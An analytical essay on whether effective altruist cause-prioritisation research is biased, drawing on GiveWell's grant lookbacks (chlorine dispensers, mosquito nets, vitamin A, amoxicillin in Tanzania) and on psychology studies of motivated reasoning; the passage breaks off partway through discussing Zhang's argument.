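# How weak feedback, bias, deference and overconfident models may distort effective altruist research on priorities

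## What does this research try to do, and what would count as a systematic failure?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then doing it. The name also covers the community of donors, researchers and charity workers who pursue that project. A small group at Oxford University coined the term in 2011. *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (Dragicevic, 2022) credits the group's head, the philosopher William MacAskill, with the definitions in common use. The more exact one, from 2018, has an intellectual part (work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources) and a practical part (use the findings to improve the world). "Good" here is welfarist, meaning that only wellbeing counts for its own sake, not art or biodiversity, and impartial, meaning that a foreigner's wellbeing counts as much as a compatriot's.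 MacAskill offers both as working assumptions, open to dispute.

The research matters because ways of helping seem to differ enormously in what they achieve. Dragicevic notes that training one guide dog in the United States costs about $40,000, and that the same sum could pay for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. Dragicevic also cites a study of more than 100 health programmes, which estimated that they saved between 0.02 and 300 years of healthy life per $1,000, with a median of 5. A donor who picked one of these programmes at random would probably do much less good than one who picked the best.

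Effective altruists work mostly on health and poverty in poor countries, the welfare of farmed animals, and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Cause prioritisation* is research that ranks problems, such as malaria, factory farming or risks from AI, by how much good extra resources would do. Other researchers compare charities that work on the same problem.

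### The money and careers at stake

GiveWell, which evaluates programmes in global health and development, is the best-known of the research bodies. In its metrics for 2025, GiveWell reports directing about $427 million. Donors let its staff choose the programmes for around 95% of the money it raised that year. The total so far exceeds $3.5 billion, according to a running tally that GiveWell (2019) last updated in October 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) projects about $1 billion for 2026 alone and reports that the research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years.

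Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It works mainly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it funds AI safety, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and housing reform as well as global health. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including $157 million for technical research on AI safety. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for the three years from 2026. (The two organisations' totals therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some grants twice.)

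The other bodies move less money or influence something else, such as careers. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends animal charities. Its *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics* estimates that it influenced at least $12.3 million in donations in its 2024–2025 fiscal year, about $6.4 million of which would not otherwise have reached the charities it recommends. Rethink Priorities does research to inform other people's decisions. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025) sets out a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026, but some of the funders it advises run programmes worth hundreds of millions. 80,000 Hours tries to influence people's careers. Its *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports that staff surveyed 91 employers and learned of around 181 new placements made through its job board. The organisation now concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI, which it considers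 the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026).

So a fairly small number of researchers decide where a great deal of money goes. A donor who lets GiveWell choose is unlikely to catch its mistakes, and Coefficient Giving says it values its partnership with GiveWell partly because it can delegate.

### From a problem to a number

To compare whole problems, both 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving use a framework with three parts. Scale (or importance) is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from everyone else. Multiplied together in the right units, they yield the good that an extra dollar does:

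(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Suppose the world loses a million years of healthy life to a problem each year, and 10% more spending would solve 1% of it, saving 10,000 healthy years. If the world spends $50 million on the problem, that extra 10% costs $5 million, or $500 per healthy year. If it already spends $500 million, the same gain costs $5,000 per healthy year. This is why effective altruists care so much about how neglected a problem is.

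Some of these inputs are better measured than others. Health agencies try to measure the scale of malaria, and Reid cites a World Health Organization estimate of 610,000 deaths in 2024. For AI, 80,000 Hours argues that the stakes may be existential, that only a few thousand people work on the issue, and that people can influence laws and norms because these are still taking shape. The headcount is a rough fact, but how much of the risk another thousand people would remove is a matter of judgement that can't be settled with any dataset.

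Within a single problem, researchers can be more explicit. A *cost-effectiveness analysis* calculates the good done per unit of money, which in its simplest form is burden times effect, divided by cost. In an invented example, a charity has $1,000,000 and can protect a child with a mosquito net for two years for $20, so it protects 50,000 children. Without nets, malaria would kill 0.6% of them each year, or 600 over the two years. Nets halve that toll, so the programme averts 300 deaths at about $3,300 each.

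The real estimates are less favourable but not wildly different. GiveWell's 2021 figure for nets, which Dragicevic reproduces, was $5,500 per life saved. *EA organization updates August 2025* (2025), a community digest, credits the malaria programmes that GiveWell recommended with averting more than 200,000 deaths for over $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. Nobody can identify the children saved. Field staff can count nets and households, and trials can measure the effect of nets elsewhere, but the deaths averted in a given programme have to be calculated by multiplying such figures. Large funding decisions rest on these calculations. In August 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving announced a joint grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell had researched and recommended.

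### Noise, bias and whose mistake it is

Every input in such a calculation is somewhat wrong, and it matters how the errors combine. *Noise* is error that goes in either direction and tends to cancel out, while *bias* is error that leans one way. The table shows the difference for the invented net programme. Its first column of figures gives the charity's assumptions, and each of the other columns gives a possible set of true values.

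| | As assumed | Truth if the errors cancel | Truth if the errors lean one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child | $20 | $20 | $24 |
| Yearly malaria mortality without nets | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of deaths that nets prevent | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Deaths averted | 300 | 300 | 167 |
| Cost per death averted | $3,333 | $3,333 | $6,000 |

In the last column, no single assumption is off by an alarming amount, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might well accept all three. Together they make the programme look almost twice as good as it is. To say that research fails *systematically* is to say that its errors tend in one direction, as they do here, for a reason that will also affect the next estimate. Effective altruists readily admit that their estimates are uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't establish systematic failure.

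A group's conclusions may be biased even when none of its members is. If ten researchers each overrate a different cause, their average ranking can still be decent. But if ten careful researchers all take their mortality figure from the same report, they share any error in it, and their agreement is no further evidence that the figure is right. Telling each of them to think harder would not help much, because the problem is that their estimates are not independent.

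Disagreement about values is a separate issue, though critics and defenders both end up arguing about them. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered the bar that its global health grants must clear. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or must save healthy life at $100 a year. These two conditions are equivalent only if a year of healthy life is worth as much as giving $100,000 to such a person. No study could discover that exchange rate, because it is a judgment about what matters.

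Such views can decide a grant. Suppose one analyst counts a small child's death as the loss of 50 healthy years. The invented net programme then saves a year of healthy life for $67 and clears the bar. A colleague who considers the death a smaller loss, and counts it as 30 years, gets $111, and the programme fails. The two agree on every fact about nets, and neither has made a mistake that further evidence could expose.

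Some organisations separate values from empirical claims more clearly than others. 80,000 Hours lists its moral assumptions, such as caring about total wellbeing over the long term, separately from its empirical views about AI. Rethink Priorities maintains a tool, the Moral Parliament, for comparing trade-offs between, for example, healthcare and animal species. A reader who disagrees with the values can then reject the ranking without accusing anyone of bad research. This separation does not fully prevent bias, since a researcher can be biased in choosing a moral weight as well as a mortality rate.

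### What a critic has to show

To show a systematic failure, a critic needs to identify a mechanism that would push the estimates in a particular direction, give evidence that it operates in this research, and point to a decision that came out differently because of it. Psychologists have catalogued many biases that could affect people who rank charities, but naming one of them establishes very little.

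Critics tend to leave out whether an error would change a decision, and GiveWell's funding threshold helps to show why this matters. GiveWell scores programmes as multiples of a fixed benchmark, and early in 2026 it lowered the minimum from 8 times the benchmark to 6. One grant that year, for contraceptive supplies, scored roughly 19, so it would still go ahead if the estimate were three times too high. For a programme that scored 7, an overestimate of a fifth would reverse the decision, because the true figure would be 5.8. GiveWell expects the lower threshold to lead to $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made, and moderate bias would matter far more for those grants than for the rest of the portfolio.

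Choices between causes have no such margin. Coefficient Giving tries to equalise the return on the last dollar within causes, but only "sometimes" across them. 80,000 Hours has put nearly its whole programme behind AI and says it would change course if it stopped believing AI to be the most pressing problem. If that belief is mistaken, the mistake affects everything the organisation does. It is also much harder to trace, because there is no equivalent of the 5.8 score to find. It may therefore be impossible to prove that a cause ranking led to a wrong decision, even if its critics are right. The lack of such proof counts less against them than it would against critics of a bednet estimate.

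### How the self-criticism began

People within effective altruism raised this criticism early. *Criticism of effective altruism*, a reading list on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, includes dozens of critiques, among them Linchuan Zhang's 2021 post on motivated reasoning and entries from the philosopher David Thorstad's blog series. One of the oldest is Ben Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013). Kuhn, who then ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard, set out to write a "hypothetical apostasy", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the strongest case one can make against one's own convictions, but softened it into criticisms that seemed more plausible.

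Kuhn complained that effective altruists were "pretending to actually try". They had noticed that most people who want to improve the world seize on the first idea that suits them, but they did something similar themselves, finding options that looked acceptable by the community's standards and choosing among those by taste. Kuhn admitted to an earlier case, a plan to improve the world through software for checking mathematical proofs, which combined the two things Kuhn was best at. The community's norms did little to prevent this. Someone who wanted to write poetry could ask an online group for the best utilitarian arguments for becoming a poet, and nobody would object. Kuhn also described a group-level fault called "epistemic inertia", in which more members hold their beliefs for social reasons as a movement grows, and the consensus responds more slowly to evidence.

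Kuhn did point to a specific decision, GiveWell's choice of top charities. All three at the time worked in global health, and Kuhn thought GiveWell had ended up there because no other cause had enough data to say anything very useful about. Having good data does not make a problem the best one to work on. The mechanism is believable and its result is visible, but Kuhn's evidence was mostly observation from inside a young community, and Kuhn admitted that the arguments for other causes being better were less rigorous.

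Seven years later the worry had shifted to research that nobody was doing. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* (2020) came from a former organiser of London's effective altruists who posts as weeatquince. After nearly a decade, the author complained, bednets and AI research still topped everyone's list, and hardly anyone was comparing causes. The post graded the community's work in five areas:

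- basic investigation and comparison of many causes: 5 out of 10
- priorities under different ethical views: 0
- priorities for people with political power or influence to spend instead of money: 2
- evidence on policy and economic growth, beyond what randomised trials can test: 1
- better-supported reasoning about the long-term future: 6

That makes 28%. The marks are one person's reading of published plans and research agendas, by someone who had not spent time interviewing the organisations. Some of the marks are now out of date. For example, GiveWell had conceded in two successive annual reviews that it had failed to broaden its research as planned, but in 2025, 71% of the money it directed went to programmes outside its top charities, including some that promote policy change.

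A shortage of research does not by itself bias conclusions in any particular direction, but weeatquince suggested how it could still do harm: an organisation compares causes for a while, reaches a conclusion, specialises in it and stops comparing, and its past work leads others who might start afresh to think the field is already covered. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) notes that 80,000 Hours has had AI at the top of its list since 2016. One would expect a ranking to last a decade if it was right from the start, but also if nobody had seriously tried to overturn it.

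## How often do researchers find out whether they were right?

A mistaken ranking can also last for a decade because nothing happens to contradict it. *Feedback* is information that arrives after a judgement and shows whether the judgement was right. Effective altruists get a fair amount of feedback on some problems and almost none on others.

### Kind and wicked environments

Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between *kind* environments for learning from experience, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and *wicked* ones, where it is missing or biased. Meteorologists have a kind environment because they find out within a day whether their forecast for tomorrow was right. To illustrate biased feedback, Hogarth borrowed the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician whom colleagues admired for spotting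 typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing in between, which infected them, and became more confident with each new case.

Hogarth and two colleagues later explained the idea in terms of two settings, one where people gather information and another where they use it. Experience misleads people when the two settings don't match. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes the abstract of their paper.

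In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses decide well under pressure, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly don't. Because these forecasters and stock pickers can feel just as sure of themselves, Kahneman and Klein thought confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

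Someone who has ranked causes for fifteen years has had plenty of practice but may never have learned how a single ranking turned out. Explicit calculation helps because other people can inspect it, but the analyst still has to rely on judgment for many of the inputs.

### The person who pays is not the person who benefits

A shoe shop owner soon learns if the shoes are bad, because the people who wear them also pay for them and stop coming back. In charity, the people who pay are not the people who use what is bought. A donor in London pays for a mosquito net, a family in the Congo may or may not sleep under it, and the donor's next gift depends on what the charity reports.

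*Before funding the next aid project, ask what became of the last* (Hughes, 2026) cites a survey for the Charity Commission for England and Wales in which public trust depended most on whether donations reached the cause and whether they made a real difference. But that difference is slow to appear. In Hughes's hypothetical example, a director can tell the trustees at their next quarterly meeting how many people came to a business class, but it may take more than a year to learn whether anyone earns a steadier living. Even a conscientious director will be tempted to run the class again before finding out if their funding depends on attendance.

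An evaluator such as GiveWell can partly make up for the missing customer, because it can move its money elsewhere when a programme falls short of expectations. But it first has to find this out, which is much easier in some causes than in others.

| Cause | What researchers could observe | When | Can they see what would have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | Nets in use, infections, child deaths | Months to three years | Fairly well, from trials and from areas that got nets at different times |
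| Childhood treatments valued for higher adult earnings | The children's later incomes | Decades | Only where a trial followed the children into adulthood |
| Policy advocacy and advice to governments | Laws, budgets, medicine stocks | Years | Rarely, since officials may have wanted the change anyway |
| Campaigns for farmed animals | Company pledges, then the removal of cages | Months for pledges, years for compliance | Partly, by comparison with other companies, but campaigners choose targets they expect to give in |
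| Existential risk | Safety measures, near misses, and the catastrophe itself at most once | Possibly never | No |

Even in the upper rows, researchers get limited feedback. For example, GiveWell cuts the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87% without knowing whether this makes its estimate more accurate. GiveWell concedes in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it has the same problem with most of the parameters it uses.

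### GiveWell checks its own grants

Until 2025, GiveWell kept track of its charities but never formally compared what a grant had achieved with what GiveWell had predicted. It now does this in a *lookback*, usually two or three years after a grant. Staff collect monitoring data, update the research behind the original estimate, build a new cost-effectiveness analysis and compare it with the original. The table covers five lookbacks.

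| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What it later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to caregivers who have infants vaccinated, northern Nigeria ($17 million) | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A for young children, Nigeria (first $5.5 million spent of a $7.5 million grant) | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers, Kenya, Uganda and Malawi (about $65 million) | About 5 million users | About 2 million users |
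| Against Malaria Foundation: mosquito nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Child deaths down by about 25% | Down by about a quarter |
| Results for Development: supply of a pneumonia drug, Tanzania ($13 million) | 5 times the benchmark | 9 times, with a middle range of 2 to 13 |

Nobody counted deaths for the first two rows of the table. New Incentives did better than expected because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, greater efficiency and the fall of the Nigerian currency. GiveWell had no new trial of the payments' effect on mortality. Program director Alex Cohen recalled in GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that the estimate had been close to the funding threshold and that staff had wondered whether to make the grant.

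The vitamin A programme's failure was less visible. The programme reached close to the expected number of children, so checking delivery alone would not have revealed a problem. But new data suggested that GiveWell had overestimated how many Nigerian children lacked vitamin A and underestimated how many would have received supplements without the programme. GiveWell now assumes that supplements cut the risk of death by 1% to 11% in the places it models, compared with 19% in the trials. Because it chooses locations more carefully, it still rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times its benchmark.

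Twelve days after publishing these first lookbacks, GiveWell found an error in them. It had estimated that its $120 million for New Incentives would avert 27,000 deaths, but the figure should have been about 45,000. The lookback was therefore wrong by a factor of 1.7, almost as much as the original forecast.

#### The dispensers

The chlorine grant is the most instructive of the five, because for two years the feedback on it looked excellent. A dispenser is a tank of chlorine beside a rural water point, with a valve that people turn to dose their container before filling it. GiveWell recommended the grant in January 2022, after new evidence led it to estimate that water treatment cuts child deaths by 14%, up from around 3%. By the end of 2023, Evidence Action was running 3% more dispensers than planned, for 8% less money. Its monitoring found a chlorination rate of 56%, against a forecast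 of 55%, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant.

The first sign of trouble came when researchers on a separate study in Kenya, which happened to cover some of the same villages, found much less chlorine in people's water. Evidence Action then had 69 villages surveyed twice, once by its own staff using their routine method and once by independent enumerators who tried to visit every household. The second survey implied about 40% fewer users in Kenya. In September 2025 GiveWell lowered its estimate for the whole grant from 7 times its benchmark to 5. For Uganda and Malawi, where it had no direct evidence of a problem, it assumed a shortfall of 25%.

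That guess was far too mild. An independent survey in those two countries found only about a third as many users as GiveWell had believed, according to staff in GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*. GiveWell did not renew the funding, and Evidence Action is closing its dispenser programme in Malawi and keeping just over half of it in Uganda.

Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* is unusually frank about the causes. The volunteers who looked after the dispensers also drew up the lists of households to survey, and these lists left out many people who had stopped using chlorine or had never started. Employees who worked alongside the programme team collected the data, and everyone wanted the programme to succeed. They read each test by matching the water's colour to a wheel by eye, which left room for generous readings. Supervisors telephoned 5–10% of the households again,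 but this only confirmed that staff had followed the procedure. GiveWell counts five or six separate faults and blames no single one for the gap. The faults biased the results in the same direction and multiplied, like the three modest errors in the invented net programme.

This bias probably changed a decision. A third of the original 7 is a little over 2, and GiveWell was then considering grants that scored between 5 and 8. If its staff had known the true number of users, they would probably have rejected the grant or made it much smaller. GiveWell maintains that approving it was right given what was known in 2022, but agrees that it should have paid for independent checks sooner. Its recent safe-water grants all include external surveys, but these measure how many people use chlorine, not how many lives it saves. GiveWell still estimates lives saved from pooled trials with a wide margin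 of error, and it does not know whether a trial large enough to narrow that margin is feasible.

#### The nets

Congolese provinces hold their mosquito net campaigns at different times, which gave GiveWell something close to an experiment. Its researchers linked households in a large national health survey to the dates of local campaigns and compared children born at different points in the cycle. They also compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where one side had just received nets and the other had not. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the risk of death fell by around a quarter, which was close to what GiveWell had assumed.

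GiveWell also sent interviewers to five provinces, favouring places where campaigns had run into difficulty. They heard about fraud, nets turned into rafts, and distributors who gave extra nets to people they knew. Staff had expected some such losses and already allowed for them.

The findings affected the $276 million grant of August 2026. Right after a campaign, more than 80% of infants slept under a net, but two years later only about half did, and after three years about a fifth. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that campaigns will therefore take place every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces with high child mortality. GiveWell has hired an outside researcher to replicate the mortality analysis and was still reviewing the results when it announced the grant.

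Cohen told the webinar audience that the idea and the data for this analysis had been available before, but GiveWell had lacked the staff time to do it. AI coding tools have since made the work easier. Researchers could therefore get some of the feedback they seem to lack if they spent the time to collect it.

#### The pneumonia drug

Results for Development bought amoxicillin for Tanzania's health facilities and advised the government on how to forecast demand and manage supply. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. The government wanted this too, however, and might have managed it alone. To estimate what would have happened without the grant, surveyors also tracked other medicines. Between May 2020 and March 2022, stocks changed as follows, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the programme:

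- amoxicillin: from 80% of facilities to 90%
- packs of zinc and rehydration salts: from 69% to 59%
- iron and folic acid: from 76% to 90%
- paracetamol: from 62% to 99%

The grant did a lot of good if amoxicillin would otherwise have fared like the zinc packs, but it achieved nothing over those two years if amoxicillin would have fared like paracetamol. There is a case for using the zinc packs as the comparison because they lost the same outside funding as amoxicillin in 2016, but GiveWell admits that it should have chosen the comparison before seeing the data.

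GiveWell met similar difficulties in a wider review of five programmes that advise governments, including this one (GiveWell, 2026). For three of them it had both its grantees' figures and official ones, and in two cases the two sets differed. Surveys commissioned by Evidence Action showed that the share of Indian schoolchildren taking iron supplements had risen by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17 points. GiveWell concluded that it would make all these grants again, though it was highly uncertain about this.

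### A century in which nothing happens

At the far end of the range, a researcher may wait a lifetime and learn almost nothing. Suppose one expert puts the risk of some global catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A hundred years pass without one. If the risk is constant, the probability of such a century is

- (1 − 1/1,000)^100 ≈ 0.905 on the first view
- (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.990 on the second

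The quiet century favours the lower figure by a factor of 0.990/0.905, or about 1.09. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 52%. It would take more than 2,500 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1.

The historical record is more useful against very high estimates. If the annual risk were 1 in 100, a century would pass safely only 37% of the time. But a funder who wants to know whether a grant worked has a harder task than either expert. A programme that cut an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 by a tenth would raise the chance of a safe century from 90.5% to 91.4%, and no one could detect that difference by observing a single century. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, everyone who looks back will see an unbroken record of survival, whatever the risk was.

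### What researchers use instead

People who can't observe the outcome look for earlier evidence, such as near misses. But a false alarm at a missile-warning station may show that the system is fragile, or that its safeguards work, since somebody caught the mistake. Two people who disagree about nuclear risk can therefore both become more confident in their views after learning about the same false alarm.

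Precursors are smaller events of the same kind. Disease outbreaks are common enough to count, but a researcher who uses outbreaks that kill thousands to estimate the chance of one that kills billions has to assume how quickly outbreaks become rarer as they get larger. An engineered pandemic might not fit that pattern.

Intermediate outcomes, such as dispensers installed or laws passed, are often easy to measure, but they are informative only if the next step follows. In East Africa, the dispensers went in on schedule, but most people didn't use them. The equivalent for existential risk would be a safety rule that governments adopt but that has no effect on the danger. Researchers couldn't discover that with a household survey, as they can with dispenser use.

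Approval from informed people can also substitute for results. Officials in all three government programmes that GiveWell staff visited praised the work and gave specific examples of its usefulness. GiveWell treats this praise cautiously because officials may feel pressure to be positive, especially with the grantee in the room. Researchers on speculative causes depend much more on approval, which comes largely from colleagues who share their assumptions.

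Further funding may only repeat the funder's first opinion, even though it looks like a judgement of results. When GiveWell renewed the Tanzanian grant in 2019, it recorded three forecasts, at 40%, 35% and 5%, about whether it would name the programme a top charity by the end of 2023. Two of them added a condition about cost-effectiveness. GiveWell did not name the programme a top charity, so all three resolved as "no", although it now thinks the grants were plausibly good enough to make again. The forecasts could test how well staff predicted their own organisation's judgement, but not whether more children survived pneumonia.

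### Wide uncertainty or bias?

A defender of this research could argue that weak feedback is a reason for less certainty but not evidence of bias, since an unchecked estimate could as easily be too low as too high. GiveWell's ranges are already wide. In an illustrative model of nets in Uganda, its best guess was 18 times its benchmark, with a 25% chance that the true value was below 7 and a 25% chance that it was above 27. The lookbacks are also mixed. Of the five grants, one did much better than forecast, two did much worse, and GiveWell judges that the other two came out roughly as expected. Five grants that GiveWell selected itself are too few to reveal a moderate bias, but they don't support the claim that its estimates are generally inflated.

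Wider uncertainty may not change what a donor should do. A donor who wants to do the most good on average will rank options by their average, and widening the range around two estimates doesn't change their order if the averages stay the same. But wider uncertainty does make further research more valuable, and is a reason to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse.

I find the defence right about weak feedback taken alone, with one exception.

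Funders get results only from the programmes they fund. If GiveWell had turned down New Incentives, it would probably never have learned that the cost would halve. Researchers who overrate a programme will eventually see disappointing data, if anyone collects it, but they get no data on a programme they wrongly reject. As a result, good options tend to stay undiscovered and the funded ones look worse over time, which is the opposite of what most critics allege.

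Weak feedback doesn't bias estimates upward unless something else pushes them up, as the hopes of Evidence Action's staff seem to have done. It then lets the error go uncorrected. Correcting the estimates for the dispensers took about four years, and began with a study that someone had set up for another purpose. A researcher who overrates a way of reducing existential risk may never be corrected.

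## Does wanting a particular answer bias the estimates?

Evidence Action's staff wanted the chlorine dispensers to work, and they could get favourable results without cheating. *Motivated reasoning* means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. It differs from lying because the person believes the figure they report.

Motivated reasoning also differs from the many biases that don't depend on what the analyst wants. An analyst who starts from an out-of-date mortality rate and adjusts it too little will be wrong whether or not they like the result, and will correct the estimate when given a newer rate. An analyst who hopes the programme is good may instead look for faults in the newer rate.

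### How a wish affects a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained how wanting a particular answer could bias someone's reasoning without their noticing. Someone who hopes to do well at university searches their memory for relevant facts and recalls more successes than failures. The facts are true and seem to support the conclusion, so the search feels objective. But Kunda argued that people need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't build one.

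In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men who consumed a lot and men who consumed little showed no such difference. Women who drank a lot of coffee might have doubted the article simply because they had heard that coffee is safe, but men who drank a lot had presumably heard the same things, and the article did not threaten them.

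In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague used two versions of a study, in which caffeine either worsened a disease or slowed it. Readers who had reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. They still rated its strong points above its weak ones, but less generously than other readers did.

If Kunda is right, wishful thinking can distort an estimate more when the evidence constrains the answer less. An analyst can hardly distort the price of a mosquito net, which is on the invoice, but has more room to distort an estimate of the share of AI risk that another thousand researchers would remove, because there is no comparable record to check it against.

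Wanting to be accurate helps up to a point. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Effective altruists who publish their spreadsheets are in roughly that position. But careful thought can still be biased. In a study about raising the drinking age, the people who cared most about the issue thought harder about the arguments on both sides but also found more fault with those they disagreed with.

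### Does intelligence protect against it?

Many effective altruists are good with numbers, and one might hope that this protects them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some participants the study tested a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun-control version:

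| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without | 107 | 21 |

In the data, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the data favour gun control. It is easy to conclude the opposite by comparing only the number of cities where crime rose, which was 223 with gun control and 107 without. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

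Most people (59%) gave the wrong answer. Among the top tenth on a numeracy test, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so when the subject was guns. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it suited their politics than if it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer the shortcut gives.

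Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the finding about numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. They then ran a larger test with 2,355 Americans and five topics. People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, or 8.1 points after allowing for their existing beliefs about the topic. But this gap was no larger among numerate people, who were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, had found something similar among 746 Western Europeans who interpreted data about immigration.

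A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether one of the failed replications was convincing, and the original authors suggested that small, unrepresentative samples explained the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore confirmed with one of those authors that their own panel was representative enough.

The evidence now suggests that ability neither protects against this bias nor makes it worse. Stanovich and two colleagues (2013) had also found, from wider research on *myside bias* (the tendency to judge arguments by whether they favour one's own side), that the size of the bias had "very little relation to intelligence".

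Ability does not help people to notice their own biases either. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. Most people thought themselves less prone than others, which is called the *bias blind spot*, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. People with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the biases. Cleverer people still do better than average on most of the standard tests of bias, so the study does not show that they are more biased. It does suggest that an analyst's sincere feeling of being objective is very weak evidence of objectivity.

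None of these experiments involved professionals who spend months on a single estimate, so we can't infer from a 9-point difference on a puzzle about gun control whether such people would inflate a figure, or by how much.

### How small leanings multiply

Linchuan Zhang's 2021 post on motivated reasoning quotes a consultant who found this bias in their own work. In the 1990s, a startup hired the consultant to work on a new medical device. The company was honest, applied no pressure and did not ask to see publications in advance, but it paid well and provided good dinners and pleasant trips. The consultant felt objective throughout. About ten years after the work ended, the consultant reread the resulting cost-effectiveness analysis and saw that they had leaned slightly towards the device at almost every choice, so the "base case" was closer to a best case. The peer reviewers had missed this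 because each estimate was reasonable by itself.

If an analysis multiplies ten inputs and the analyst shifts each by 10% in the programme's favour, the result will be about 2.6 times (1.1^10) what it should be. The table shows the overstatement for other cases.

| Number of inputs | Each 5% too favourable | Each 10% | Each 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.2 times |
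| 20 | 2.7 times | 6.7 times | 38 times |

Random errors distort the final figure much less than errors that all go in the same direction. If each of the ten inputs were equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.1, the final figure would typically be off by a factor of about 1.35, in either direction. An analyst whose ten errors all favoured the programme could easily change a decision. A programme whose true value is 2.4 times GiveWell's benchmark would score 6.2, above the current minimum of 6.

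Real analyses are usually less fragile than this. Some inputs are measured too well for analysts to distort them much, and others are added rather than multiplied, so overstating each by 10% overstates their total by only 10%. If every charity's score were 2.6 times too high, the ranking would also stay the same, although donors would be too optimistic about all of them. The ranking goes wrong when analysts want some options to win more than others, or when the estimate for one cause depends on more inputs that are open to judgment. Both problems can affect comparisons between malaria and AI.

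### Zhang's argument

Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, argued in five steps:

1. Motivated reasoning is common, hard to detect and bad for forming accurate beliefs.
2. It does more harm when the people who make the arguments are mostly those who already accept the conclusion.
3. Effective altruists have no special protection from either problem, and their circumstances probably make both worse.
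4. What one can observe of their research is consistent with this.
5. Finding the best ways to help depends on accurate beliefs, so the damage to the whole project is serious.

The experiments support the first step reasonably well. The second step is about who joins a field and who speaks up, and this selection can distort a debate even if nobody in it reasons badly.

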